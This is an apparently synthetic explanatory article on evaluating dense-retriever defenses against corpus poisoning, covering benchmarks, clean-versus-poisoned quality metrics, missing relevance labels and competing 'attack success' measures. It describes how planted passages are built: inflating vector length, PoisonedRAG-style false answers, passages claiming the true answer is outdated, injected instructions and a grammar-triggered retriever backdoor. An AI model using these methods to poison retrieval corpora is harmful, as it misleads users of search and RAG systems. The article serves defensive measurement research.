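# Measuring the trade-off between poisoning robustness and retrieval quality in dense retrievers

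## Dense retrieval, poisoned passages and the benchmarks

A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and passages into vectors (long lists of numbers) and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Search engines use dense retrievers, as do chatbots that look up text before they answer. The collection being searched, called the corpus, often comes from sources that anyone can write to, such as Wikipedia, forums or the open web. Corpus poisoning means inserting or editing passages in the corpus so that the retriever will return them.

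Several published defenses reduce how often a retriever returns planted passages. Because a defense also runs when nobody is attacking, the owner of a search system needs a measure of its effect on ordinary search before turning it on. A defense that blocks every planted passage but loses a tenth of the relevant ones may suit a medical chatbot but not a library catalogue. Weighing robustness against retrieval quality requires some knowledge of how the retriever ranks passages, what the attacker wants and which collections researchers test on.

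### How a dense retriever ranks passages

Older search methods such as BM25, the standard one, reward passages that contain the query's terms, so a search for "heart attack" can miss a passage on "myocardial infarction". Dense retrieval tries to avoid this with two neural networks, a query encoder and a passage encoder, which map queries and passages into a shared vector space. Some systems use a single network for both. Developers typically train the encoders on pairs of matching texts, moving the vectors of each pair closer together and those of non-matching texts further apart.

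The passage encoder computes a vector for each passage in advance, and the system stores these vectors in an index. When a query arrives, the system encodes only the query and finds the nearest stored vectors, which makes it practical to search millions of passages. Once a new passage's vector is in the index, the passage can be retrieved like any other, without retraining.

"Nearest" can mean two things. Write **q** for the query's vector and **p** for the passage's. The inner product, also called the dot product, is

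**q** · **p** = ‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖ cos θ

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length and θ is the angle between the two. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out and keeps only cos θ. The query's length is the same for every passage, so it never changes the ranking, but under the inner product the passage's length does. Take a query vector of length 1. A passage of length 1 at an angle of 30 degrees scores 0.87, and a passage of length 3 at 60 degrees scores 1.5, so the second one wins although it points further away from the query. Under cosine similarity the first wins, 0.87 to 0.5.

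The scoring rule matters for security. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* that a single passage cannot point towards many unrelated queries at once, so an attacker who wants to reach all of them under the inner product should mainly make the passage's vector long. This does not work against cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Newer retrievers mostly use cosine similarity. Of the eight dense models that Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) compared in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, only Contriever, released in 2022, scores by inner product, while the other seven, from 2024 and 2025, score by cosine. Much of the attack literature relies on Contriever, so some of its findings may be more about inner-product scoring than about dense retrieval in general.

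The system then keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages. The value of *k* varies between studies (5 and 20 are both common) and determines what counts as a successful attack. A planted passage at rank 12, for example, counts as a success when *k* is 20 but not when it is 5. In larger systems, a second model, the re-ranker, then reorders these passages by processing each one together with the query. Doing this for the whole corpus would take far too long.

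In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system retrieves the top *k* passages for a question and places them in a language model's prompt as context for its answer. A planted passage that reaches the top *k* can then change the answer, and the user may never see that passage.

### Two aims an attacker can have

Corpus poisoning leaves the retriever's weights unchanged. The attacker only needs to get text into the collection, by editing a Wikipedia page, putting up a website that a crawler will visit, or adding a file to a company's internal store as an insider. Training-data poisoning requires access at a much earlier stage, because the attacker corrupts the examples from which the model learns. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate from earlier work that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

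Attacks of this kind fall into two families, and the difference lies in what the attacker wants.

In a universal attack, the attacker tries to get a few passages retrieved for as many queries as possible, including queries he has never seen. Zhong and colleagues describe this attack on dense retrievers. The attacker has a sample of queries like those users send, builds a set of passages much smaller than the corpus, and succeeds on a new query if at least one of those passages ranks in the top *k*. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) states the same goal as maximizing a passage's expected similarity to a query drawn at random from the users' distribution. The passages don't have to make sense or answer anything. Attackers can use them for spam, advertising or propaganda, or simply to make the search engine worse.

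In a query-targeted attack, the attacker chooses specific questions in advance and ignores all others. In *PoisonedRAG*, the best-known example, the attacker also chooses a false answer to each question, such as "Tim Cook" for who runs OpenAI. The attacker then inserts a few texts per question, five by default, and succeeds if the language model gives the chosen answer. Zou and colleagues divide this into two conditions. The retriever must return the text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the text must lead the model to the false answer once it is in the prompt (the generation condition). *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack limited to one text per question.

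Universal and query-targeted attacks affect retrieval metrics differently. A successful universal attack pushes relevant passages down the ranking for a large share of all queries, so ordinary search quality on the poisoned corpus should fall noticeably. A query-targeted attack on a hundred questions could succeed on every one and hardly change an average over several thousand. A defense can also look good against one kind of attack and do little against the other, because passages written to match all queries tend to be unusual in ways that a passage about a single question need not be. A targeted attacker also needs the language model to give the false answer once the passage is retrieved. When Zou and colleagues tested the method of Zhong and colleagues on Zou and colleagues' target questions, the retriever returned the poisoned passages almost every time, but the language model almost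 never gave the false answer.

### The collections

Researchers need a corpus, a set of queries and a record of which passages are relevant to each query to measure either effect. They nearly always borrow these from ordinary retrieval research. The six collections below recur in this literature, and their sizes come from *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021).

| Collection | Material and task | Passages | Test queries | Relevant passages per query (average) |
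|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Wikipedia, question answering | 2,681,468 | 3,452 | 1.2 |
| MS MARCO | Web pages, passage retrieval | 8,841,823 | 6,980 | 1.1 |
| FiQA | Finance, question answering | 57,638 | 648 | 2.6 |
| ArguAna | Debates, argument retrieval | 8,674 | 1,406 | 1.0 |
| SciFact | Scientific papers, fact checking | 5,183 | 300 | 1.1 |
| NFCorpus | Biomedicine, document retrieval | 3,633 | 323 | 38.2 |

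The largest corpus, MS MARCO, holds about 2,400 times as many passages as the smallest, NFCorpus. Fifty planted passages are a negligible share of MS MARCO but more than 1% of NFCorpus. Su and colleagues tested on random samples of 10,000 passages because an attack's success depends on corpus size. The number of queries also matters. A single query that goes from found to not found lowers the share of successful queries by a third of a percentage point on SciFact, but by only about 0.014 points on MS MARCO. A reported drop of half a point on SciFact could therefore reflect a change in only one or two queries.

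Benchmark names can also mislead. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Natural Questions with 21 million documents, nearly eight times as many as the version in the table. The 6,980 MS MARCO queries labelled "test" come from the benchmark's development set. A reader comparing two papers' results on Natural Questions should first check that both searched the same corpus.

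The BEIR benchmark combines 18 such datasets from nine kinds of task, including fact checking, citation prediction and the search for duplicate questions. It is designed to test zero-shot generalization, meaning how well a retriever does on subjects and query types it was not trained on. MS MARCO is the usual training set, so Thakur and colleagues report scores on it separately and keep it out of the zero-shot comparison. They found that a model's score in the domain it was trained on is a poor guide to its score elsewhere. If a defense involves retraining on MS MARCO, quality there may hold up while quality on finance questions or biomedical articles drops, and an evaluation on MS MARCO alone would miss the loss. BEIR is therefore a sensible choice for measuring how much a defense reduces retrieval quality.

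The benchmark is less suited to measuring attacks. Thakur and colleagues call it "robust" in the sense of steadiness across subjects, and none of the six collections was designed for security work. They contain no planted passages or list of questions an attacker might care about, and they set no limit on how much he may insert, so each research team supplies its own. As a result, two attacks can both be scored on Natural Questions but with different sets of queries. Zhong and colleagues used the full set of test queries, while Zou and colleagues used 100 selected questions, drawn ten at a time.

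Liu and colleagues confirm that attack and defense research usually reuses ordinary datasets, though they also list a few purpose-built ones. DARA, with about 164,000 documents, tests whether a detector can spot documents altered to raise their position in a re-ranker's results. This is a related problem, but DARA does not supply a common set of poisoned passages for dense retrievers.

### Where a defense can act

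A defense on the retriever's side can step in at five points between the making of the model and the final list of results.

- In training, developers can show the encoders adversarial passages and teach them to rank these low, which changes the vector of every text, harmless ones included.
- At the embedding stage, the system can alter passage vectors after the encoder has produced them, for instance by capping their length.
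- In scoring, the owner can replace the rule that compares the vectors, with cosine similarity in place of the inner product as the simplest case.
- In reranking, a second model can reorder the candidates and push planted passages down, provided that enough relevant ones are among the candidates to take their place.
- By filtering, the system can remove suspicious passages altogether, either from the corpus beforehand or from the results, for example because a language model finds their wording very improbable.

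These types of defence overlap. For example, capping lengths at a very low value makes all passage vectors the same length, which produces the same ranking as cosine similarity. The defences differ more clearly in how they can harm ordinary search. Retraining or a new scoring rule can shift every ranking a little, for better or worse. A filter keeps the remaining passages in the same order, but a relevant passage that it wrongly removes is lost for every query. In a collection such as SciFact, most queries have only one relevant passage, so losing it usually leaves nothing relevant to retrieve.

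### Four measurements

Liu and colleagues call a ranking model adversarially robust if adding adversarial documents to the original test data changes its ranking score by no more than a chosen tolerance. A model can meet this definition and still retrieve poorly. For example, a retriever that returned passages at random from millions would pass, since a few planted passages would hardly change its already very low score. Measuring how much a defense lowers retrieval quality also requires testing the undefended system, which makes four runs, with each system scored before and after the adversarial documents are added.

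| | Clean corpus | Poisoned corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Defense off | Ordinary quality today | Quality under attack, and how often poison is retrieved |
| Defense on | Ordinary quality with the defense | Quality under attack, and how often poison still gets through |

The left column shows how much retrieval quality the defense loses on the clean corpus, and the right column shows how much it gains under attack. Without the left column, a defense that makes ordinary search worse can appear only to improve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defense lowers a system's score on the clean corpus from 0.50 to 0.46 and raises its score under attack from 0.30 to 0.45. The scores under attack show a 50% improvement, but users get the lower score of 0.46 whenever there is no attack. Whether the defense is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, which no benchmark can measure.

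The four runs should use the same queries, relevance judgments and *k*. The poison is harder to hold constant. If the defense changes the encoder, passages built against the old encoder may fail simply because the model is different. The fourth run then provides little evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who builds new passages for the changed encoder.

Even careful papers tend to fill in only part of the grid. Zhong and colleagues tested a cap on vector length and reported, for each setting, the retrieval accuracy without an attack and the attack's success rate. Their table covers all four runs and shows the cap's benefit alongside any loss of accuracy. But it omits retrieval accuracy with the poison in the corpus, which is needed to tell how many users would still have found a relevant passage.

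## Measuring retrieval quality when there is no attack

Researchers score each query's ranked list against the benchmark's relevance judgments and usually report the average over all queries. Clean effectiveness is this average on a corpus without planted passages. A defense that barely lowers clean effectiveness on one metric can lower it substantially on another.

### Three scores for one ranked list

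For a given query, let *R* be the number of relevant passages in the whole corpus. Let relᵢ be 1 if the passage at rank *i* is relevant and 0 if it is not. Then

Recall@k = (rel₁ + rel₂ + … + relₖ) / R

Success@k = 1 if at least one of the top k passages is relevant, otherwise 0

The order of passages within the top *k* makes no difference to either score. It does affect nDCG@k (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives a relevant passage less credit the lower it ranks:

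DCG@k = rel₁/log₂(2) + rel₂/log₂(3) + … + relₖ/log₂(k + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

IDCG@k is the DCG@k of the best possible list, with all the relevant passages at the top, so a perfect ranking has an nDCG@k of 1. Some collections grade relevance instead of marking it yes or no (NFCorpus has three levels), and relᵢ then reflects the grade. Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 for BEIR because recall ignores rank and several other rank-based scores don't work with graded judgments.

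If a retriever ranks a query's three relevant passages 2nd, 5th and 14th, DCG@10 is 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. An ideal ranking would have a DCG@10 of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so nDCG@10 is 1.02 / 2.13 = 0.48. Recall@10 is 2/3, or 0.67, and Success@10 is 1. With a cut-off of 20, nDCG rises to 0.60 and recall to 1.

When a query has only one relevant passage, as most do in MS MARCO, Natural Questions and SciFact, Recall@k and Success@k are equal. nDCG@k is then 1/log₂(r + 1), where *r* is the passage's rank, or 0 if the passage is below rank *k*. This gives 1.00 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.39 at rank 5 and 0.29 at rank 10. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 therefore lowers nDCG@k more than a fall from rank 2 to rank 8.

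Recall@10 and Success@10 differ more when queries have many relevant passages. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for BM25 on clean corpora. On SciFact, Recall@10 is 0.781 and Success@10 is 0.800. On NFCorpus, they are 0.146 and 0.678. Recall@10 is low on NFCorpus partly because queries there have about 38 relevant passages on average, and the top 10 results can include at most 10 of those 38, a recall of about 0.26.

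### What a change of rank does to each score

Suppose a query has one relevant passage and a defense changes that passage's rank.

| Change | nDCG@10 | Success@5 | Success@20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rank 1 to rank 5 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Rank 5 to rank 6 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Rank 10 to rank 11 | 0.29 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Rank 1 to removed | 1.00 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

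In the first row, nDCG@10 falls by 61% while Success@20 doesn't change. A paper could truthfully report no loss in top-20 accuracy (another name for Success@20) for a defense that did this to every query. In the second row, the evidence moves from rank 5 to rank 6 and nDCG@10 hardly changes, but a chatbot that passes only the top five passages to its language model would lose the evidence altogether.

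Which score matters more depends on how the results are used. Someone scanning a page of search results benefits from having the right passage first. A RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into the prompt, so Success@k is a fair summary if *k* is the number of passages the system uses and one passage is enough to answer the question. If the answer must combine several passages, recall is a better measure.

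Defense papers measure retrieval quality with different metrics. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate, the share of queries for which the retriever returns at least one "golden" (relevant) document. This is Success@*k*, but the paper doesn't specify *k* in its definition, and a defense can lose much more at *k* = 5 than at *k* = 20. A query with several golden documents still counts as a full success if the defense loses all but one of them. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) reports Recall@5, defined as the share of queries whose gold document is in the top five. With one gold document per query, this too is Success@5. The paper also reports mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the first relevant passage. MRR is even more sensitive than nDCG to changes at the top of the ranking.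 If the first relevant passage falls from rank 1 to rank 5, the query's reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.2.

Studies of whole RAG systems often report answer accuracy, the share of questions that the language model answers correctly. This is closest to what a chatbot's users care about, but it is an imprecise measure of retriever quality. A model that learned an answer in training may give it even when the retriever misses the relevant passage, so a defense can make the retriever miss many relevant passages and leave answer accuracy almost unchanged. The loss would show up later, on questions whose answers the model didn't learn in training, such as those about a company's internal files.

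### Absolute drops, relative drops and averages

A drop from 0.50 to 0.45 is an absolute drop of five points and a relative drop of 10%. Results can rank differently depending on which of the two is reported. In tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues on FiQA, one of their defenses, RAGMask, lowered the success rate of the retriever Multilingual E5 from 79% to 67% and that of ANCE, an older retriever, from 33% to 20%. The absolute drops are nearly equal, at 12 and 13 points, but the relative drops are 15% for Multilingual E5 and 39% for ANCE.

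Neither the absolute drop nor the relative drop is always the better measure. The absolute drop measures how many more queries per hundred will fail, while the relative drop measures how much of the system's usefulness is lost. Absolute drops are misleading when the starting score is very low. On Kumar and colleagues' version of NFCorpus, a retriever had a Recall@5 of 0.019 before any defense, so no defense could have lowered it by more than two points. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from scores that low. If a paper reports the starting score alongside the drop, readers can calculate both figures.

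Averages can also hide a loss in a single retriever. The main text of *RAGPart & RAGMask* gives drops averaged over four retrievers. For RAGMask on FiQA, the average drop is about 15 points, but ANCE lost two-fifths of its successes.

Averages over datasets carry the same risk, since a defense could score well on average and still rank much worse on one dataset. Thakur and colleagues found this pattern in a comparison that didn't involve defenses. ColBERT, a retriever that keeps a separate vector for each word or word piece, scored 2.5% above BM25 on average over 18 datasets but beat it on only nine of them. On Touché-2020, a collection of arguments on disputed questions, ColBERT's nDCG@10 was 0.202, which is 45% below BM25's 0.367.

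The measured drop in quality also depends on how scores are averaged. If a defense lowers the score by 0.10 on SciFact, which has 300 queries, and leaves it unchanged on MS MARCO, which has 6,980, the average of the two datasets' scores falls by 0.05. Averaging over all the queries instead gives a drop of 0.004, because MS MARCO supplies 96% of them. Li and colleagues consider plain averages misleading because datasets differ in size and difficulty. They use linear mixed-effects models, which treat each dataset's difficulty as a random offset and estimate a retriever's typical score with that offset removed. This makes comparisons between retrievers fairer, but the result is still an average, and the owner of a single corpus needs the score on the dataset most like it.

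### Quality on a poisoned corpus is a different quantity

Researchers can also compute nDCG after an attack, with planted passages in the corpus. The formula stays the same, and planted passages count as irrelevant. The score can fall because planted passages rank above relevant ones, even when the relevant passages are no less similar to the query than before.

Suppose five planted passages occupy ranks 1 to 5. A relevant passage that was first is now sixth, and its credit in nDCG@10 drops from 1.00 to 0.36. One that was second keeps 53% of its credit, and one that was fifth keeps 75%. Any relevant passage that was at rank 6 or below leaves the top ten and gets no credit.

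Sung and colleagues measured this with BGE-small, a compact dense retriever that scores by cosine similarity. For each query, they wrote five passages consisting of the query's own text, then ran the query against the corpus plus those five passages. nDCG@10 fell from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact and from 0.345 to 0.137 on NFCorpus, so BGE-small kept 38% and 40% of its score. If five passages push a top-ranked one down to sixth place, 36% of the score remains, so displacement alone could account for nearly all of the drop.

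Appending the kind of text attackers use to give a language model instructions hardly changed the SciFact score (0.271), but the NFCorpus score recovered to 0.205. NFCorpus queries average only about three words, so the added text probably outweighed the part that matched.

nDCG can fall sharply even when relevant passages are still being retrieved. In the same study's BM25 runs on SciFact, five planted passages per query cut nDCG@10 from 0.662 to 0.255, but Success@10 only from 0.800 to 0.740. For most queries, the top ten still included a relevant passage, but now alongside planted ones. nDCG also scores a planted passage the same as a harmless irrelevant one, so it does not measure how much harm the planted passages do. That requires a separate count of how often they reach the top results.

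When a defense removes planted passages, relevant ones move back up the ranking, and this gain can mask a loss on the clean corpus. Sung and colleagues tested a simple filter on both the clean and the poisoned corpus. It rejects any passage containing nearly all of the query's terms, with rarer terms counting for more. The retriever is a hybrid of BM25 and an older vector method, not a neural dense retriever, but the gain can mask the loss in the same way. All figures are nDCG@10.

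| | Clean corpus | Poisoned corpus |
|---|---:|---:|
| SciFact, filter off | 0.465 | 0.183 |
| SciFact, filter on | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| NFCorpus, filter off | 0.267 | 0.160 |
| NFCorpus, filter on | 0.134 | 0.138 |

On SciFact, the filter lowers nDCG by 0.025 in normal use and raises it by 0.257 under attack. If nDCG were all that mattered, the filter would be worth using once about 9% of queries were under this kind of attack, because 0.025/(0.025 + 0.257) is 0.09. The true threshold is probably lower, since a planted passage can do more harm than an irrelevant one. On NFCorpus, the filter halves nDCG in normal use and also lowers it under attack, so no rate of attack would justify the filter by this measure. The likely reason is again that the queries are short, and a legitimate passage about the subject can easily contain all of two or three terms. Sung and colleagues also point out that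 the filter suits this particular attack because the planted passages repeat the whole query.

Comparing a defense with the wrong baseline can hide a loss in retrieval quality. RAGuard combines a retriever that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned on synthetic poison with a filter that discards the retrieved passage with the most suspicious influence on the language model's answer. Kumar and colleagues say that Recall@5 on the poisoned corpus stays within 0.03 of the clean baseline. That baseline, 0.282, is the score of the retriever on a clean corpus without fine-tuning or the filter. With 30% poison, the fine-tuned retriever scored 0.318 on its own and 0.274 with the filter. The filter therefore lowered Recall@5 by 0.044, or 14%, but the loss against the baseline is only 0.008 because the gain from fine-tuning offsets most of it. They report no run of the filter on a clean corpus, so its effect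 when there is no attack is unknown. The fine-tuned retriever scored higher with 30% poison than on the clean corpus (0.301), so a score under attack is a poor substitute for a clean one.

The two runs should also use the same settings. RAGMask hides a few words of a passage at a time and checks how far the passage's similarity to the query drops. In the appendix to *RAGPart & RAGMask*, the length of the hidden stretch is 1 in the table of clean success rates and 10 in the table of attack results. Unless one label is wrong, the tables describe different versions of the defense, and the first does not show how much clean retrieval quality is lost in exchange for the protection reported in the second.

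### Good passages that nobody has labelled

All these scores rely on relevance judgments, which are far from complete. MS MARCO's development queries and passages form about 62 billion query-passage pairs, so people can judge only a tiny fraction of them. The scoring software treats any passage that nobody has judged for a query as irrelevant to it.

Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, describe how the MS MARCO labels were made. Bing found documents for each query, software extracted ten candidate passages, and an assessor picked one, or occasionally more, that contained an answer. The assessors did not have to find every answer or the best one. As a result, 94% of the development queries have a single labelled passage, and none has more than four.

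To see how this affects the scores, Arabzadeh and colleagues ran a search system consisting of BM25 and two neural re-rankers. It ranked a passage other than the labelled one first for 5,112 queries (73%). They showed crowd workers both passages side by side, without saying which was which, and asked which answered the question better. The workers preferred the system's choice in 58.6% of cases, although MS MARCO's scoring counts each of those choices as a mistake.

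Crowd workers also make errors, and the study includes a rough check on them. When the system ranked the labelled passage first, workers compared it with the system's second choice and preferred the labelled passage about two-thirds of the time. Preferring one passage also doesn't mean the other is irrelevant, since both may answer the query. For the query "what is ladder move", the labelled passage is about climbing the career ladder and the workers preferred one about an instruction in industrial programming, but the user could have meant either.

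New labels can change which system looks best. For 500 queries, Arabzadeh and colleagues collected the top passages from a dozen systems, had workers compare them in pairs and used the winning passages as the new labels. A hypothetical system that always ranked an originally labelled passage first, and so had a perfect MRR of 1 on the original labels, scored 0.332 on the new ones. Several real systems scored above 0.55. The order of the leading systems also changed considerably, and the system that had been third on the leaderboard fell behind those that had been fourth and fifth.

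This error affects some retrievers more than others. Thakur and colleagues examined TREC-COVID, a collection of papers on COVID-19 with unusually thorough judgments, nearly 500 relevant documents per query. Even there, annotators had not judged 14.4% of the top-ten results of the dense retriever ANCE, against 6.4% for BM25. The two retrievers' scores were nearly tied, but ANCE took a clear lead after Thakur and colleagues judged the missing documents, rising from 0.654 to 0.735 while BM25 rose from 0.656 to 0.668.

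A study of chatbots, *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), finds a larger gap. When the top five results contained no labelled passage, it asked language models to judge whether those results could still answer the question. The models judged that they could in 28% of such cases for BM25 and 72% for a stronger hybrid retriever. Language models may be lenient judges, but correcting for leniency only lowered the figures to 25% and 70%. Some of the supposed misses could be identified without a judge, because the results contained a near-verbatim copy of the labelled passage under a different identifier.

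Missing labels can make a defense's clean score too low or too high. If the defense moves a better, unlabelled passage above the labelled one, nDCG drops from 1.00 to 0.63 even though the results have improved. If a filter removes the labelled passage and an equally good unlabelled one takes its place, the score falls to 0 even though the user is no worse off. A filter that deletes duplicates could do this often. But if a good unlabelled passage is first and the labelled one second, a filter that wrongly deletes the first raises nDCG from 0.63 to 1.00. Scoring the retriever with and without the defense on the same judgments does not cancel these errors, because the defense changes which passages reach the top.

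Defenses that retrain the encoder on MS MARCO face this problem in both training and testing, because the training labels have the same gaps. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) describes correct passages that training treats as wrong, often because the query is vague. For one question about when a professional ice hockey body began, the passage labelled as correct gives 1997, while a passage treated as wrong gives the correct year, 1917. Retraining on such pairs teaches the encoder to rank good passages lower, and a test with similar labels may not reveal this.

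Natural Questions likely has similar gaps, because its judgments are about as sparse as MS MARCO's, but the crowd-worker figures above come only from MS MARCO and can't be used to estimate the size of the gaps in Natural Questions. On either collection, a drop of one or two points of nDCG without an attack could be a real loss, an effect of the labels, or sampling error.

Side-by-side comparison is affordable. Arabzadeh and colleagues paid $1,720, including pilot tests, to have workers compare nearly 7,000 pairs. A team testing a defense would only need to compare results for queries where the defense changes the top result.

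## Measuring how often poison is retrieved

Researchers use several metrics to count the planted passages a retriever returns, and the same attack can score 1.00 on one metric and 0.33 on another. The term "attack success rate" is also ambiguous, because it can mean how often the retriever returns a planted passage or how often the language model gives the attacker's answer.

### Four counts for one query

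Suppose an attacker plants *N* passages for a query and *m* of them reach the top *k*. For that query,

Hit@k = 1 if m ≥ 1, otherwise 0

Poison precision@k = m / k

Poison recall@k = m / N

F1@k = 2m / (k + N)

The poison retrieval rate, or ASR@k, is the average of Hit@k over all queries. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) calls this average the Poison Hit Rate and the average of m/N the Poison Recall Rate. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that the attacker wrote, and recall is the share of the attacker's passages that were retrieved. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to the formula above.

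Take a query with five planted passages, which the retriever ranks 1st, 3rd, 4th, 9th and 16th.

| k | Planted passages in top k | Hit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Hit and recall never fall as *k* grows. Precision tends to fall, because the attacker has planted only *N* passages. When *k* equals *N*, precision, recall and F1 are equal. Zou and colleagues plant five passages and retrieve five, so they report only F1.

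The number of planted passages also limits how high F1 can go. When *k* is 5, for example, this limit applies even if the retriever ranks every planted passage above every other passage, which is the best the attack could do.

| Planted passages | Hit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
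| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* allows one poisoned passage per question and retrieves five passages, so F1 is always a third of recall and cannot exceed 0.33. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues' attack, scores 0.33 in this setting on Natural Questions (NQ), against 0.96 in the original paper with five poisoned passages per question. The retriever returned 99% of the poisoned passages in the first case and 96% in the second, so the lower F1 does not mean that the attack was less successful at getting its passages retrieved.

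ASR@k has the opposite weakness, because it soon levels off as more passages are planted. Sung and colleagues planted one, three or five passages per query, each containing the whole query, and searched with their hybrid retriever. On NFCorpus, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for 88.9%, 90.7% and 91.0% of queries, respectively. If each passage had independently had an 88.9% chance, at least one of three would have reached the top ten for 99.9% of queries. But all the passages for a query shared its text, so when one failed, the others usually failed too. nDCG@10 kept falling as passages were added, from 0.230 to 0.186 to 0.160.

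The measured rate also depends on whether it counts only passages planted for the query being tested or those planted for any query. Sung and colleagues planted five passages for every NFCorpus query in the same corpus, and passages written for one query also turned up for others. With a vector method older than today's dense retrievers, 80.5% of queries had one of their own planted passages in the top ten, which they call target exposure, and 96.6% had a passage planted for any query, which they call any-poison exposure.

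ASR@k can also be above zero when the attack has no effect. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model. They corrupted part of the training data so that the retriever would return passages with grammatical errors for queries with grammatical errors, then planted 10,000 such passages in a corpus of 21 million. Corrupting the training data changes the retriever's weights, so this attack goes beyond corpus poisoning, but the metrics are the same. Even a retriever without the backdoor returned a planted passage in the top 50 for 2.1% of error-free NQ queries. The planted passages were Wikipedia text with mistakes added, and some were probably relevant to the query. A defense cannot be expected to push ASR@k below this background rate, so the rate is worth measuring.

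### Retrieved poison and corrupted answers

End-to-end attack success is the share of target questions for which the language model gives the attacker's answer. Papers that measure it usually call it "attack success rate", but other papers use that name for ASR@k.

| A query counts if | Name | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| At least one planted passage is in the top *k* | Attack success rate | Zhong and colleagues; Long and colleagues |
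| The same | Poison Hit Rate | Yin and colleagues |
| The top ten include a passage planted for that query | Target exposure | Sung and colleagues |
| The query's only planted passage is in the top five | Recall | *Practical Poisoning Attacks* |
| The language model gives the attacker's answer | Attack success rate | Zou and colleagues; *Practical Poisoning Attacks*; Yin and colleagues |

The two rates can differ greatly. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* compares several attacks on 100 NQ questions, with one planted passage per question, Contriever as the retriever and four GPT models. The last column of the table below gives the lowest and highest results among the four models.

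| Attack | Recall | F1 | End-to-end success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corpus poisoning (Zhong and colleagues' method) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 2–6% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.99 | 0.33 | 52–69% |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.30 | 67–85% |
| CorruptRAG-AS, one of the paper's own attacks | 0.98 | 0.33 | 89–97% |

The retriever returned the corpus-poisoning passage for every question, but the models almost always ignored it. The words in such a passage are chosen to make its vector close to the query's, and they contain no claim that a model could repeat. The CorruptRAG-AS passage states that the correct answer is outdated and that recent data confirm the false one. Prompt injection, which plants an instruction to give the false answer, has the lowest recall of the four attacks but is more successful than PoisonedRAG with every model. Ranking the attacks by how often the retriever returns them would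 therefore misrank the danger they pose to a chatbot.

Adding more poisoned passages does not help an attacker if their text does not convey the attacker's answer. With five passages per question on NQ, Zou and colleagues measured a retrieval F1 of 0.99 for corpus poisoning but an end-to-end success rate of only 1%. Passages that contained only the question itself had an F1 of 1.00 and a success rate of 3%. Even these low rates may overstate the poison's effect, and the 1% is not evidence of any effect, because in the same table an attack whose passages almost never reached the top five (F1 of 0.00) still "succeeded" on 2% of questions. Presumably the model sometimes gave the attacker's answer for other reasons.

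The number of planted passages in the prompt does matter for PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues tested the attack with five passages, and GPT-3.5 gave the attacker's answer to 92% of NQ questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* tested it with one passage, and the rate was 54%. The two papers judged answers by different methods, so the comparison is rough. Still, a defense that removed four of the five passages could prevent many false answers while ASR@5 stayed near 100%.

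Raising *k* can move ASR@k and end-to-end success in opposite directions. ASR@k can only rise or stay the same, but Zou and colleagues found that end-to-end success falls once *k* exceeds the number of planted passages, because every further passage in the prompt is clean. This drop does not occur with every attack. The success of the CorruptRAG attacks hardly changed between 5 and 30 retrieved passages.

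The end-to-end success rate also depends on how researchers decide that a model has given the attacker's answer. The easiest way is to search the model's reply for the answer as a string. If the attacker's answer is "no", the reply "I do not know" then counts as a success, because "not" and "know" both contain those letters. A string search can also miss a paraphrase. For PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO, *Practical Poisoning Attacks* reports a success rate of 58% by string search, 69% by a language model acting as judge and 73% by human reading. In one test on NQ, Zou and colleagues found that string search gave a higher rate than human reading, 96% compared with 88%.

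Yin and colleagues use a stricter string rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the reply contains the attacker's answer and omits the correct one. A reply such as "it used to be four, but it is now six" would not count, although it misinforms the user. For one attack on an undefended system, the success rate on MS MARCO is 59% under the strict rule and 80% under a language-model judge. If two papers used different rules, readers could mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a defense.

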